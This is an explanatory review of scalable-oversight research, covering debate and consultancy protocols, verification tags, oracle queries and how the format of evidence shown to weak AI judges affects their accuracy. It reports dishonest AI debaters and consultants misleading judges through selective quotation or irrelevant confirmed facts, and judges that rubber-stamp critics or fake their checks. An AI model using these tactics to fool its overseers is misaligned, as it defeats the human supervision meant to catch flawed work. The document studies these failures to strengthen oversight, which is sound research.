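# How the format of evidence shown to AI overseers changes oversight accuracy

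## What does an AI overseer see, and what counts as format?

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable AI system. Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of their output, which works only while those people can tell good output from bad. Researchers hope to keep the judgements accurate once models are more capable than their supervisors, usually by having other AI systems help the supervisor. The overseer can also be an AI system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) defines the field as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, and many experiments use a small language model as the judge because it is cheaper and faster than recruiting people.

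An AI judge rarely sees everything that bears on its verdict. It sees arguments and sometimes the results of checks, such as a quotation matched to its source, an answer from a fact-checking tool, or a test that a program passed or failed. These results can appear as messages in a conversation or as entries in a record that belongs to neither side. No published experiment has held the results fixed for a weak judge in a debate and changed only how they are presented, so the evidence has to come from related work, which is easy to misread without a strict definition of format.

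### Debate and consultancy

The best-known protocol is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each agent plays only to win. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, two agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali; Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge doesn't have to survey every destination, because a strong opponent will point out the weakness in an answer. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur who cannot evaluate a professional's move in Go but can count the score when the game is over. They say the central claim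 is empirical and may hold in some settings and fail in others. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recount the mixed results of experiments since then.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time. They meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a model can learn to sound truthful without being truthful. Other designs don't force the AI to defend a wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use proposer-critic debates, in which a proposer writes its own answer and a critic decides whether to agree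 with it. Their version of consultancy is the same setup without the critic.

In all these protocols the judge works from a transcript, and the participants decide most of what goes into it. The judge can end up seeing very little from each participant. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) prints a prompt in which the debater receives the question and the debate so far, thinks inside tags that hide the text from the judge and the other players, and then has 150 words to respond.

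### A judge can lack the text or lack the ability

Michael and colleagues weakened their judges by letting only the debaters read the story. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and each debater could quote at most 250 of them per turn, so a round of debate revealed no more than about 1.8% of the text. Such a judge needs the missing text and some guarantee that it is real. Irving and colleagues had already argued that debate works only if the revealed material cannot be a lie, and that arguing over a coin flip is pointless if nobody ever uncovers the coin. To provide that guarantee, Michael and colleagues highlighted verbatim quotations in yellow. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, gave debaters and judges a tool that confirms whether a quoted passage occurs in the article.

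In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the judges saw the whole problem and the proposed answer but were worse at the task than the debaters. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, the judge Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% on its own, against 62.5% for the debater Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such a judge can use evidence that makes the answer easier to check, like an input on which the proposed program fails, but seeing the puzzle again doesn't help. Carro and colleagues also created a gap in ability, by choosing judges that score below the debaters on standard benchmarks. They argue that privileged access to a text is only one narrow part of what it means to be outmatched.

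A more capable judge does not make up for a missing source text. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges, whose prices differ 10- to 17-fold, on claims about source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it does not flag, so guessing earns 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. For example, a user asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. Given the passages, the same judge found that one of them quoted $100 to $300 per square foot.

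### Format is what can change while the content stays put

The definition of format used here comes from cognitive science. In *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978), Simon called two representations informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other. Two presentations of a set of check results have the same content in this sense, because someone with either one could write out the other without omitting or adding anything. Format is any remaining difference between them.

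An ideal reasoner would give the same verdict on two presentations of the same evidence, since it could convert one into the other before judging, but real judges may not. The format effect is the difference in a judge's accuracy between the two presentations, measured on the same cases.

Simon used a separate term, computational equivalence, for representations from which a reader can draw the same inferences with about the same effort. His example is a rectangle twice as long as it is high, with one line dividing it into two squares and another running from corner to corner. A reader could work out whether the lines cross inside the rectangle by writing a proof from axioms, solving a pair of equations, or looking at a drawing. All three versions hold the same information, but most people would much prefer the drawing. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand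 Words*, attribute much of the difference in effort to search. With a plain list, the reader has to hunt for facts that belong together, whereas a diagram often keeps them in one place.

Larkin and Simon argue that a representation is only as useful as the reader's procedures for using it. Physics students who have never learned to reason from diagrams, for example, get little out of them. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues suspect that the usual fine-tuning prepares language models better for answering questions directly than for judging debates. It is therefore unclear whether tables make AI judges more or less accurate than dialogue does, and the answer could differ between judges.

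Under Simon's test, some changes that look cosmetic also count as changes to content. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to audit restaurant recommendations against excerpts from customer reviews, with or without a tag on each excerpt naming the restaurant it described. The tag is content by Simon's test, although Chen and colleagues treat it as a label that leaves the content of the evidence unchanged. Without the tags in the item they print in full, nobody could tell which of the four restaurants any of the seven excerpts was about.

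### One check result, written twice

Suppose a judge has to decide why a town closed its ferry in 1931. One debater argues that a new bridge had taken the passengers, and the other that the ferry's boiler had failed an inspection. The first debater uses a search tool and then sends the judge this message: "I ran an exact-text search of the council minutes for 'takings have fallen by half since the bridge opened', and it found one match, on page 12 of the minutes for 4 March 1931." As a record entry, the same result looks like this:

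| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The council minutes contain the words "takings have fallen by half since the bridge opened" |
| Method | Exact-text search |
| Result | One match |
| Source | Council minutes, 4 March 1931, page 12 |

A judge can reconstruct the entry from the message, but can't fully reconstruct the message from the entry, because the entry doesn't record who asked for the search. Adding a fifth field that names the first debater fixes this, provided the judge also knows the fixed wording that turns an entry into a message. The judge must also have the same assurance in both cases that the tool really returned the match. If the judge has only the debater's word for the message but knows that software wrote the entry, the two deserve different levels of trust, which is a difference in content.

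Presenting evidence as a record instead of a conversation usually changes several features of format at once. An experimenter could change only the attributed speaker by having the message come from the search tool and noting at the end which debater had requested it. Eight results can come in eight messages or in one long one. They can follow the order in which the debaters asked for them or the order of the minutes, and they can be laid out as running prose or labelled fields. With two settings each, these four features (speaker, division into turns, order and layout) make sixteen possible displays. An experiment that compares an ordinary chat with a finished record tests only two of the sixteen, so it can't show which feature caused a change in accuracy.

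The order of evidence can itself carry information. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges saw the debate transcript in one panel and the debaters' quotations in another, arranged in the order they appear in the story. This is close to a reversible change in the format of the same evidence, but the speeches alone don't show where in the story each quotation belongs, and the quotation panel does. Giving every quotation's position in both panels would remove that difference. Every judge saw both panels at once, so the study could not isolate the effect of the rearrangement.

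A record often comes with access to the source, for instance when its last field is a link, but that access is not part of the format. A judge who can open page 12 may find that the next paragraph reports a condemned boiler, which neither the message nor the record would have revealed. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the worst judge with the source scored almost 0.19 higher in balanced accuracy than the best judge without it. An effect of that size could easily be larger than any effect of layout, so a fair test has to give the page to both groups of judges or to neither.

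### What a record can lose

Records in practice are often shorter than the conversations they replace. For an ideal judge, shortening can never be a gain. The reason is the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Let *X* be the full transcript, *Y* the correct answer, and *t* any procedure that turns the transcript into a record. Then

*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

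where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The record cannot tell an ideal judge more about the answer than the transcript did. If *t* is reversible, the same inequality applies to the return journey, and the two quantities must be equal. A pure change of format therefore leaves the information exactly where it was.

Losing information can also be harmless. According to Kumar and colleagues, a summary is adequate if any two situations it describes in the same way deserve the same verdict, whatever output the judge is looking at. A record of the ferry case could leave out the weather on 4 March but not the boiler.

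Real judges have limited time and skill, and for them the inequality can fail. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encryption to make the point. With unlimited computing power a reader could recover the plain text from the encrypted one, so in the classical theory both are equally informative about anything one might want to predict. Anyone who has to read the encrypted version learns next to nothing from it. Xu and colleagues define a quantity that captures the difference,

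*I*<sub>V</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | ∅) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*),

in which V is the set of prediction methods within the reader's reach. Each *H* is the lowest average surprise at the true answer that any of those methods can achieve, without *X* in the first term and with it in the second. Decryption raises this usable information from about zero, although by Simon's definition it changes only the format. Cutting material can raise it too, if the cut spares a weak judge a search it would have botched.

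The order of the material can matter to a limited reader for the same reason. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that classical information does not depend on order, yet language models learn English better from left to right than backwards. They studied what models learn from training data, not how models judge debates, so how much order matters to a judge remains open.

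### How far should a check result move the judge?

Knowing how a judge should use evidence helps us tell whether one format makes the judge more accurate. The standard answer in probability theory is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a result if the first answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* uses this ratio to measure the strength of the evidence, and holds that the evidence affects the comparison between the two hypotheses only through this ratio.

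Suppose the sentence about halved takings had a 30% chance of appearing in the minutes if the bridge ended the ferry service, and a 10% chance if the boiler did. The sentence is three times as likely if the bridge was the cause, so a judge who started at even odds should now be 75% confident that it was.

Suppose the debater has the tool confirm that the last crossing took place on 30 April. The claim is true and exactly matches a reliable source. But the ferry had to make a last crossing on some day, and neither explanation makes 30 April more likely, so the ratio is 1 and the judge should stay at 50%. Verifying a quotation establishes only that the words are in the document, so even several confirmed results can give the judge no reason to favour one answer. Once the judge has the match from page 12, a second message about the same match is also no further evidence for the bridge.

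The calculation also shows why it matters who asked for the check. Suppose ten different sentences would each have served the first debater, every one with the same 30% and 10% chances of a match, independently of the rest. The debater searches for all ten and reports a single hit. The chance of at least one hit is about 97% if the bridge is to blame and about 65% if the boiler is. The ratio has dropped from 3 to roughly 1.5, and the judge should be 60% confident instead of 75%. The sentence and the match are the same as before, but the debater found them in a different way. For an ideal judge to give the match its proper weight, the record needs to show how it was found, including the nine searches the debater did not mention.

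## Do verification results help a weak judge in a debate?

Experimenters have given debate judges verification results in two ways. Some mark the quotations in a debater's speech as genuine or unconfirmed. Others let the judge ask a few factual questions of an oracle, a trusted model that can read the text hidden from the judge. Judges who see marked quotations do far better than judges who see only the question, but most of these experiments can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the arguments around them. In a series of experiments in 2026, judges given one or two oracle queries made more mistakes than judges given none. The same experimenters also showed judges the oracle's answers as a table, the closest anyone has come to directly testing format.

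### Marked quotations

In the study by Michael and colleagues, human judges saw genuine quotations highlighted in yellow. When people argued, the judges chose the right answer 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy. When GPT-4 argued, they were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, too close to tell apart. The highlighting was the same throughout, so these differences reflect who was arguing and whether anyone argued back.

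Consultants could still mislead judges by choosing genuine quotations selectively. Human consultants revealed more new text per round than two human debaters combined (402 characters versus 362), yet those defending the wrong answer still won 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues automated the check for AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). A debater puts tags around anything it quotes. A program then checks whether the quotation appears word for word in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation, and replaces the debater's tags with ones that mean "verified" or "unverified". The program ignores quotations without tags, and the judge is told to distrust those too. Human judges saw colours instead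 of tags, green for verified and yellow for unverified. In the study by Michael and colleagues, yellow had marked genuine quotations.

The AI judges in this experiment reached 76% accuracy in debate and 54% in consultancy, against 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60% in the same three conditions. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause, present in 67% of cases, was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, even though the check that marks quotations had worked as intended.

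Khan and colleagues also ran debates with quotations and no arguments, and others with arguments and no quotations. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Kenton and colleagues infer that the quotation check contributed more to the judges' accuracy than the debating did. A list of verified quotations looks a lot like a neutral record, but it differed from the speeches in content as well as format. The speeches contained arguments that the list left out, including the ones that helped the dishonest side, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of format.

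Kenton and colleagues used nearly the same check on three reading tasks, with AI judges of four strengths. They renamed the tag from "quote" to "passage" because models asked for a "quote" often looked for a character's dialogue and found none in articles without characters. On these tasks, judges did better with debate than with consultancy or when answering alone without the article. The exception was the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than alone. Every judge did best when it read the article itself. Elasky and Nakasako likewise conclude from the wider literature that debate shows promise when the judge must rely on quoted evidence, but that its advantage disappears once the judge has the full text.

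### What happens when the marks change

Michael and colleagues kept their verification tags fixed, as did Kenton and colleagues. Khan and colleagues varied theirs in a side experiment on 150 questions. They took finished transcripts and either deleted the tags or changed "verified" to "unverified", sometimes for the debater with the correct answer and sometimes for the opponent.

Under Khan and colleagues' early instructions, the AI judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. They then explained the tags more explicitly and told the judge to consider them while reasoning. After that, accuracy was high when the incorrect debater's quotations were tagged "unverified" and low when the correct debater's were.

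These edits changed the content of the evidence, since deleting a tag removes the result of a check and switching it reports the opposite result. The experiment still matters for the question of format because it shows that an AI judge can be given a check result and not use it. Such a judge would score the same whether the results appeared in a table or a chat. Anyone comparing formats therefore has to establish first that the judge's verdict changes when the results change.

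### A judge with a few questions to ask

An oracle lets the judge decide what gets checked, a choice that marked quotations leave to the debaters. Maiorino's *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes* reports on a project that grew out of a collaborator's small pilot, which was meant to test how a judge's accuracy changed as it was allowed to ask more questions.

The collaborator had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three invented worlds and 106 questions about them. The worlds were invented so that no judge could know the facts beforehand. Each question came with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a trading league relative to its rival. The correct answer was that it had strengthened the league, by forcing it to develop iron smelting while the rival lost toll revenue. In each debate,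 two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Three debates per question produced 318 transcripts.

The judge, either Llama 3.3 70B or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, read the transcript but not the description. It could ask the oracle, another copy of the 70B model, whether the text supported a particular assertion. The oracle answered "yes" if it did, "no" if the text contradicted the assertion, and "not addressed" if it did neither. Both judges date from 2024 and are small by current standards.

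The table shows the share of debates that the dishonest side won. The last two columns show each rise divided by its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. A ratio of about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Judge | Queries | Dishonest side won | Rise over no queries (points) | Ratio if all judgments are independent | Ratio if transcripts on one question always agree |
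|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 0 | 1.9% | | | |
| 70B | 1 | 8.8% | 6.9 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 70B | 2 | 9.4% | 7.5 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 70B | 5 | 5.3% | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 8B | 0 | 18.6% | | | |
| 8B | 1 | 21.4% | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 8B | 2 | 26.1% | 7.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 8B | 5 | 23.0% | 4.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The two ratios differ because three transcripts share each question. If a question is confusing, the judge may get all three wrong, and three such errors are weaker evidence than three errors on unrelated questions. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (3 − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between transcripts on the same question. At *ρ* = 1 the 318 judgments are worth only 106, and every ratio shrinks by a factor of √3. The truth lies somewhere between the two columns. (Both leave out the fact that every condition reused the same transcripts, which normally makes a comparison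 sharper.)

The 70B judge's decline with one or two queries passes the significance threshold even under the strictest correction. The judge made 6 errors with no queries, 28 with one and 30 with two. The 8B judge's decline with two queries passes the threshold only if *ρ* is below about 0.2, and its other changes are well within noise.

The 70B judge made no errors on 39 transcripts with 20 queries each, but this sample is too small to show that more queries restored its accuracy. A judge with a 1.9% error rate would have about a 48% chance of judging all 39 correctly, and one with a 5.3% error rate would have a 12% chance.

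### How an answer could mislead

To find out what had gone wrong, the collaborator read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries but incorrectly with them, and saw two patterns. Maiorino has since withdrawn the conclusions about mechanism, for reasons given below, but both patterns are still reasonable hypotheses.

One pattern was a misleading "no". The judge would ask about a largely true statement by the honest debater, the oracle would answer "no", and the judge would then rule against the honest side. About 60% of the 70B judge's new errors were of this kind. The other pattern, an irrelevant "yes", accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's new errors. The judge asked about a true statement by the dishonest debater and gave that debater credit when the oracle confirmed it. In the blockade debate, for instance, the dishonest side might point out that the rival kept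 control of the mountain passes, and the oracle might confirm it. But the rival could have held the passes whichever side gained from the blockade, so the confirmation should barely change the judge's view.

A judge with only one query is especially prone to both errors. It sees a single verified fact among several pages of unverified argument and may give that fact far too much weight. With more queries, it could also check the other side's claims.

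### The penalty paid "without dispute"

One misleading "no" illustrates the difference between content and format. The judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text said that the Directorate had paid, but not whether anyone had disputed the penalty. The judge received a "no" and could easily have concluded that the Directorate never paid.

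One remedy is to split the claim in two. The oracle would answer "yes" to the statement that the Directorate paid 200 units, and "not addressed" to the statement that nobody disputed the penalty. These two answers give the judge more information than the reply to the original claim, because the judge can work out what that reply should be from the answers but not the reverse. Any gain in accuracy could therefore come from the extra information. Splitting also takes two queries, so a fair comparison would have to allow both groups of judges the same number.

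An experimenter could instead change only the labels, replacing every "no" with "the text contradicts this claim" for one group of judges and giving both groups the same definitions of the three replies. Each reply in one version would correspond to exactly one in the other, so both groups would get the same information. If judges did better with the longer wording, that would be a format effect. The longer wording would not have helped this judge, because the reply would still have been false. The text didn't contradict the claim, and the correct reply was "not addressed".

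The oracle may in fact have given that reply. Maiorino and the collaborator audited the pilot's software and found that it had turned every "not addressed" into a "no", so the judges could not tell whether a "no" meant that a claim was contradicted or just not addressed. They also found that almost all of the judges' queries had reached the oracle in garbled form, so the "yes" replies are also in doubt.

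### What survived the repairs

In the funding proposal on Manifund, a site that raises money for charitable projects, Maiorino had written that the most likely disappointing outcome was for the pilot's failure modes to be artefacts of its design. This proved partly right. On the same 318 transcripts with the bugs fixed, a few oracle queries still raised the judges' error rate, but by 3.4 percentage points instead of 7.2. Deliberately restoring the bugs suggested that they had caused about half of the original effect. In the pilot, the judges had also seemed to recover with more queries, but this did not reappear.

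The old transcripts were also flawed because each debater knew the opponent's case in advance. Maiorino therefore generated new debates with blind opening statements for the next run, and later had two models judge them again with different numbers of queries. The last run used new worlds and much stronger models.

| Run | Queries, compared with none | Rise in judge error (points) | 95% interval |
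|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, reanalysed | A few | 7.2 | 4.6 to 10.2 |
| Same transcripts, bugs fixed | A few | 3.4 | 1.3 to 5.9 |
| New debates | Two | 3.9 | 2.2 to 5.7 |
| New debates, judged again | One | 3.8 | 1.8 to 5.8 |
| New worlds, frontier models | One | 0.77 | 0.43 to 1.10 |

The estimate for the new debates has been corrected. Each debate was supposed to appear twice with the answers in swapped positions, but the software never swapped them, so the correct answer was always in the same position. If a judge favours one position, and asking questions strengthens or weakens that preference, the error rate can change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Maiorino withdrew the claim that the run had followed its registered plan and reweighted the data to balance the sides, which gave a rise of 4.56 points. Reweighting can't fully replace the missing half of the design, but the three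 middle rows of the table agree closely, and a harm of three or four points for judges of this kind looks fairly solid.

### Stronger judges

The last run almost didn't happen because strong judges made mistakes on fewer than 10% of questions without any queries. This triggered a stopping rule that Maiorino had registered in advance, since so few errors would leave little chance of seeing a pattern. Harder questions didn't help, because the remaining errors came from ambiguity. Maiorino and the collaborator then chose a stronger model for the dishonest debater (Claude Fable 5.1) than for the honest one (Claude Sonnet 5.5), and disclosed this change to the design. Seven judges decided 1,070 questions under six conditions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the oracle.

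The judges were wrong 4.34% of the time without queries and 5.11% with one query, and six of the seven did worse with one query. With two queries the rise was 0.21 points, which could be chance, and with six queries the error rate was back at 4.29%. Most of the errors came from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was wrong on 21% of questions without queries. The other six judges' error rates ranged from 0.2% to 2.9%.

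Even the small rise with one query is uncertain. A classifier was supposed to block queries that simply asked for the answer, but in an audit of 840 sessions, about one in ten of the queries it let through broke that rule or may have broken it. By Maiorino's worst-case calculation, the rise would disappear if such queries had flipped the verdict in about 0.25% of sessions. Asking outright for the answer would probably help a judge, so these queries may have hidden some harm. They could also explain part of the recovery at six queries, but the data can't show whether they had either effect.

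Maiorino concludes that a small budget of queries can hurt a judge, and that the harm is small for strong judges. The shrinking estimates fit that view, but the final run had new questions, new debaters and a better oracle as well as a stronger judge. And when two models judged the earlier debates, error rose by 5.3 points for the larger one, Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion parameters), and by only 2.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B, an increase that could be due to chance.

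In the final run, the judges' errors fell most when they could read the description of the world and look up the facts themselves. They were wrong 0.59% of the time with the description alone and 2.41% of the time, about four times as often, when they also read the debate. No number of oracle queries in the run brought the error rate close to either figure.

### The same answers as a table

After fixing the bugs, Maiorino and the collaborator put the queries and answers from the judges' exchanges with the oracle into a neutral table and showed it to a judge whose context did not include the earlier exchange. According to Maiorino, this removed "a large share of the harm", which suggests that bad facts were not the only cause. Other possible causes, in Maiorino's view, are the conversational presentation, the structure of turns, and the judge's commitment to its earlier questions.

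This experiment comes closer to isolating format than any other with debate judges, because both versions used the same evidence. But one version showed a conversation to the judge that had asked the questions, while the other showed a table to a judge that had not. A judge that chose to ask about the penalty may treat the answer as decisive in either format. Showing the table to the judge that asked the questions, and the conversation to one that didn't, would separate the effect of format from the effect of asking.

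Another result from the repaired pilot supports the idea that conversation itself lowers accuracy somewhat. Some judges received placebo turns, which had the form of an exchange with the oracle but carried no information. Error rose by 1.6 points, nearly half of the 3.4-point rise with real answers. Empty turns don't change the evidence, so this is close to a pure effect of format. Some doubt remains because an extra turn also makes the judge write more, and the judge then reads its own words along with everything else.

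The possible gain from a table is modest. In the repaired pilot, judges did 3.4 points worse with real answers from the oracle than with no oracle, so a table that removed all of the harm would recover only about that much. The table made the check results less harmful but did not make them useful.

The larger run on new debates was less conclusive. It included what Maiorino calls the packaging contrast, which apparently measures how much the presentation of the evidence matters apart from its content. The contrast was positive under a strict scoring rule but inconclusive under a rule that seems to count only valid verdicts. Because the result depends on how unusable verdicts are scored, it is weak evidence of a format effect, and it is weaker still because the run did not swap answer positions. The final run varied the number of queries and access to the source but not the presentation,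 so we still don't know whether a table would prevent the small harm that a single query does to a frontier judge.

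## Do weak judges check what critics say or take it on trust?

A judge can check a critic's objection or take it on trust. If a critic says that a program fails on the input 0, the judge can trace the program on that input to see what it prints, or it can give the objection weight because a critic made it. Both approaches can lead to the correct verdict when the critic is right, but only a judge that checks has a good chance of noticing when the critic is wrong. The same applies to a neutral record, which a judge might test against the task or simply believe.

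Elasky and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, from judges who could see the whole task and the proposed answer. They conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats what the critic says as a claim to check. The evidence for the first condition is fairly good, but the second is harder to establish.

### The proposer-critic experiment

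The proposer and the critic are copies of the same strong model. The critic first says whether it agrees with the proposed answer, and why. Both then give speeches in two rounds, and neither sees the other's speech until the round ends. A weaker judge then decides whether the answer is correct. The critic gains nothing by objecting to a good answer, since both sides win if it endorses a correct one and both lose if it endorses a wrong one.

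Elasky and colleagues compared four versions of what the judge sees: the answer alone, the answer with the proposer's defence of it (consultancy), the answer with the critic's opening statement, and the full debate. They used 976 competitive programming problems, where a program must pass hidden tests, and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the output grid must match the target exactly.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well just by approving everything. For correct answers,

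F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts, and *FN* the number of correct answers it rejects. The same formula gives a score for wrong answers once "correct" and "wrong" trade places, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A judge that accepted every answer from Claude Opus 4.6 on the puzzles would be right about 61% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.38, because its score on wrong answers would be zero.

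Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, answered 75 of the 120 puzzles correctly and 45 incorrectly. After consultancy, the judge Gemini 3 Flash accepted 22 wrong answers and rejected one correct answer. Its F1 score was 0.87 for correct answers and 0.67 for wrong ones, an average of 0.77. After debate, it accepted 10 wrong answers and rejected no correct ones, which raised the average to 0.91. Accuracy rose from 81% to 92%.

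The table gives results for all five pairs of models, with the percentage of tasks each model solves alone in brackets. The last two columns show how often the judge did some checking of its own before reaching a correct verdict. Each column gives a range because it covers both a shorter and a longer format.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain over consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
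|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

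Debate clearly helped the first three pairs. For the other two, the experiment was large enough to detect a gain of about three to five points and found none. Where debate helped, judges mostly stopped accepting wrong answers. This is the more valuable correction if the verdicts serve as rewards in training, since accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for flawed work.

Of the five debaters, the two whose critiques didn't help differed from the others in being little or no better than their judges at classifying answers. The gpt-oss critic scored slightly lower than its judge did when the judge saw only the answer, and the smaller Qwen critic scored only 0.7 points higher than its judge. Being better at checking answers than at producing them doesn't explain which critics helped, because this was true of all five debaters.

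### What checking looks like

One programming problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other node is a child of the root. The proposer's program rejected only values of *s* below *n*, so it would try to build some trees that can't exist. Without a critic, Qwen3.5-35B traced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, filled a table with ticks, and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived the bound itself and traced the program on *n* = 3, *s* = 3. The smallest possible sum for three nodes is 5, so the judge rejected the program.

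In another problem, a program printed 4 for the input 0 when the correct answer was 1. The critic named this input but wrongly said the program would print 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then wrote a table of checks in which the row for 0 relied on a special case that wasn't in the program. It declared the critic mistaken with a confidence of 0.99. Elasky and colleagues describe this as treating the critic's objection as testimony, but the judge didn't believe the critic either, and wrote what looked like a check without doing one.

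That makes checking hard to measure from what a judge writes. The rates in the table come from Claude Opus, which read samples of the judges' responses and labelled whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing code or deriving a rule. No person had checked these labels by reading the responses themselves. Each rate for the programming tasks rests on 51 to 89 responses, so sampling error alone could put it off by 10 to 13 points. For the Qwen3-4B judge, the fall from 67% in consultancy to 53% in debate could be chance. The fall from 61% with the answer alone to 25% with the critic's opening added is too large to be explained by chance.

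The drop in checking did not make the weaker judges less accurate. The gpt-oss judge checked far less once it had a critic to read, yet its macro-F1 hardly changed. This makes sense if the critic and the judge are about equally good, since relying on the critic then loses little accuracy. But the experiment can't show whether checking is necessary for debate to help, because no pair combined a much better critic with a judge that rarely checked. In three pairs, the critic was much better than the judge and the judge checked often, and in the other two, neither was true.

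### Copying a good critic would also help

A judge can benefit from a more accurate critic without checking its claims, because a judge that always adopts the critic's stance will be exactly as accurate as the critic. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. That result is consistent with copying, but also with the judge checking the critic's claims and usually finding them sound.

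Elasky and colleagues reran the judging step for the larger Qwen pair with a bigger judge, with a shorter prompt, and with both changes. The shorter prompt left out the original's instructions to trace an example, distrust the proposer's defence, and find a concrete failing input before rejecting a program.

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
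| Qwen3.5-35B | Shorter | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Shorter | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

The debate scores barely differ, and all of them fall just short of the critic's own score of about 0.86, calculated from its published error rates. If the judges' own checking contributed much to these scores, a stronger judge, or one with stricter instructions, should score noticeably higher. The gain from adding a critic shrinks down the table because the judges' scores without one rise. With the bigger judge and the shorter prompt, the gain is no longer statistically significant.

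Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) have also shifted in this direction. In June 2026 they rewrote the blog post that accompanied their paper. The new version, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, still says that successful judges act as verifiers. But it adds that much of debate's performance probably comes from the critic's better ability to classify answers, and that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping", despite instructions to verify the solution itself.

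As evidence, they compare the judges' recall, the share of cases of a given kind that a judge labels correctly. Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. A judge that always copied the critic would score 1 and 0, so Qwen3.5-35B did not always copy it. But its recall dropped by 0.41, more than that of gpt-oss-20B (0.34) or Qwen3-4B (0.25), although Qwen3.5-35B had supposedly checked nearly every answer and the other two had not.

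The questions that a critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, which would lower recall without any copying. A better critic also gets a different set of questions wrong, so Elasky and colleagues warn against comparing the judges. The successful judges may not have been copying, but the figures show that a high rate of visible checking offers little assurance that a judge will catch a critic's mistakes. Changing the critic's stance while keeping the question fixed would be a better test.

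### One critique does as much as a debate

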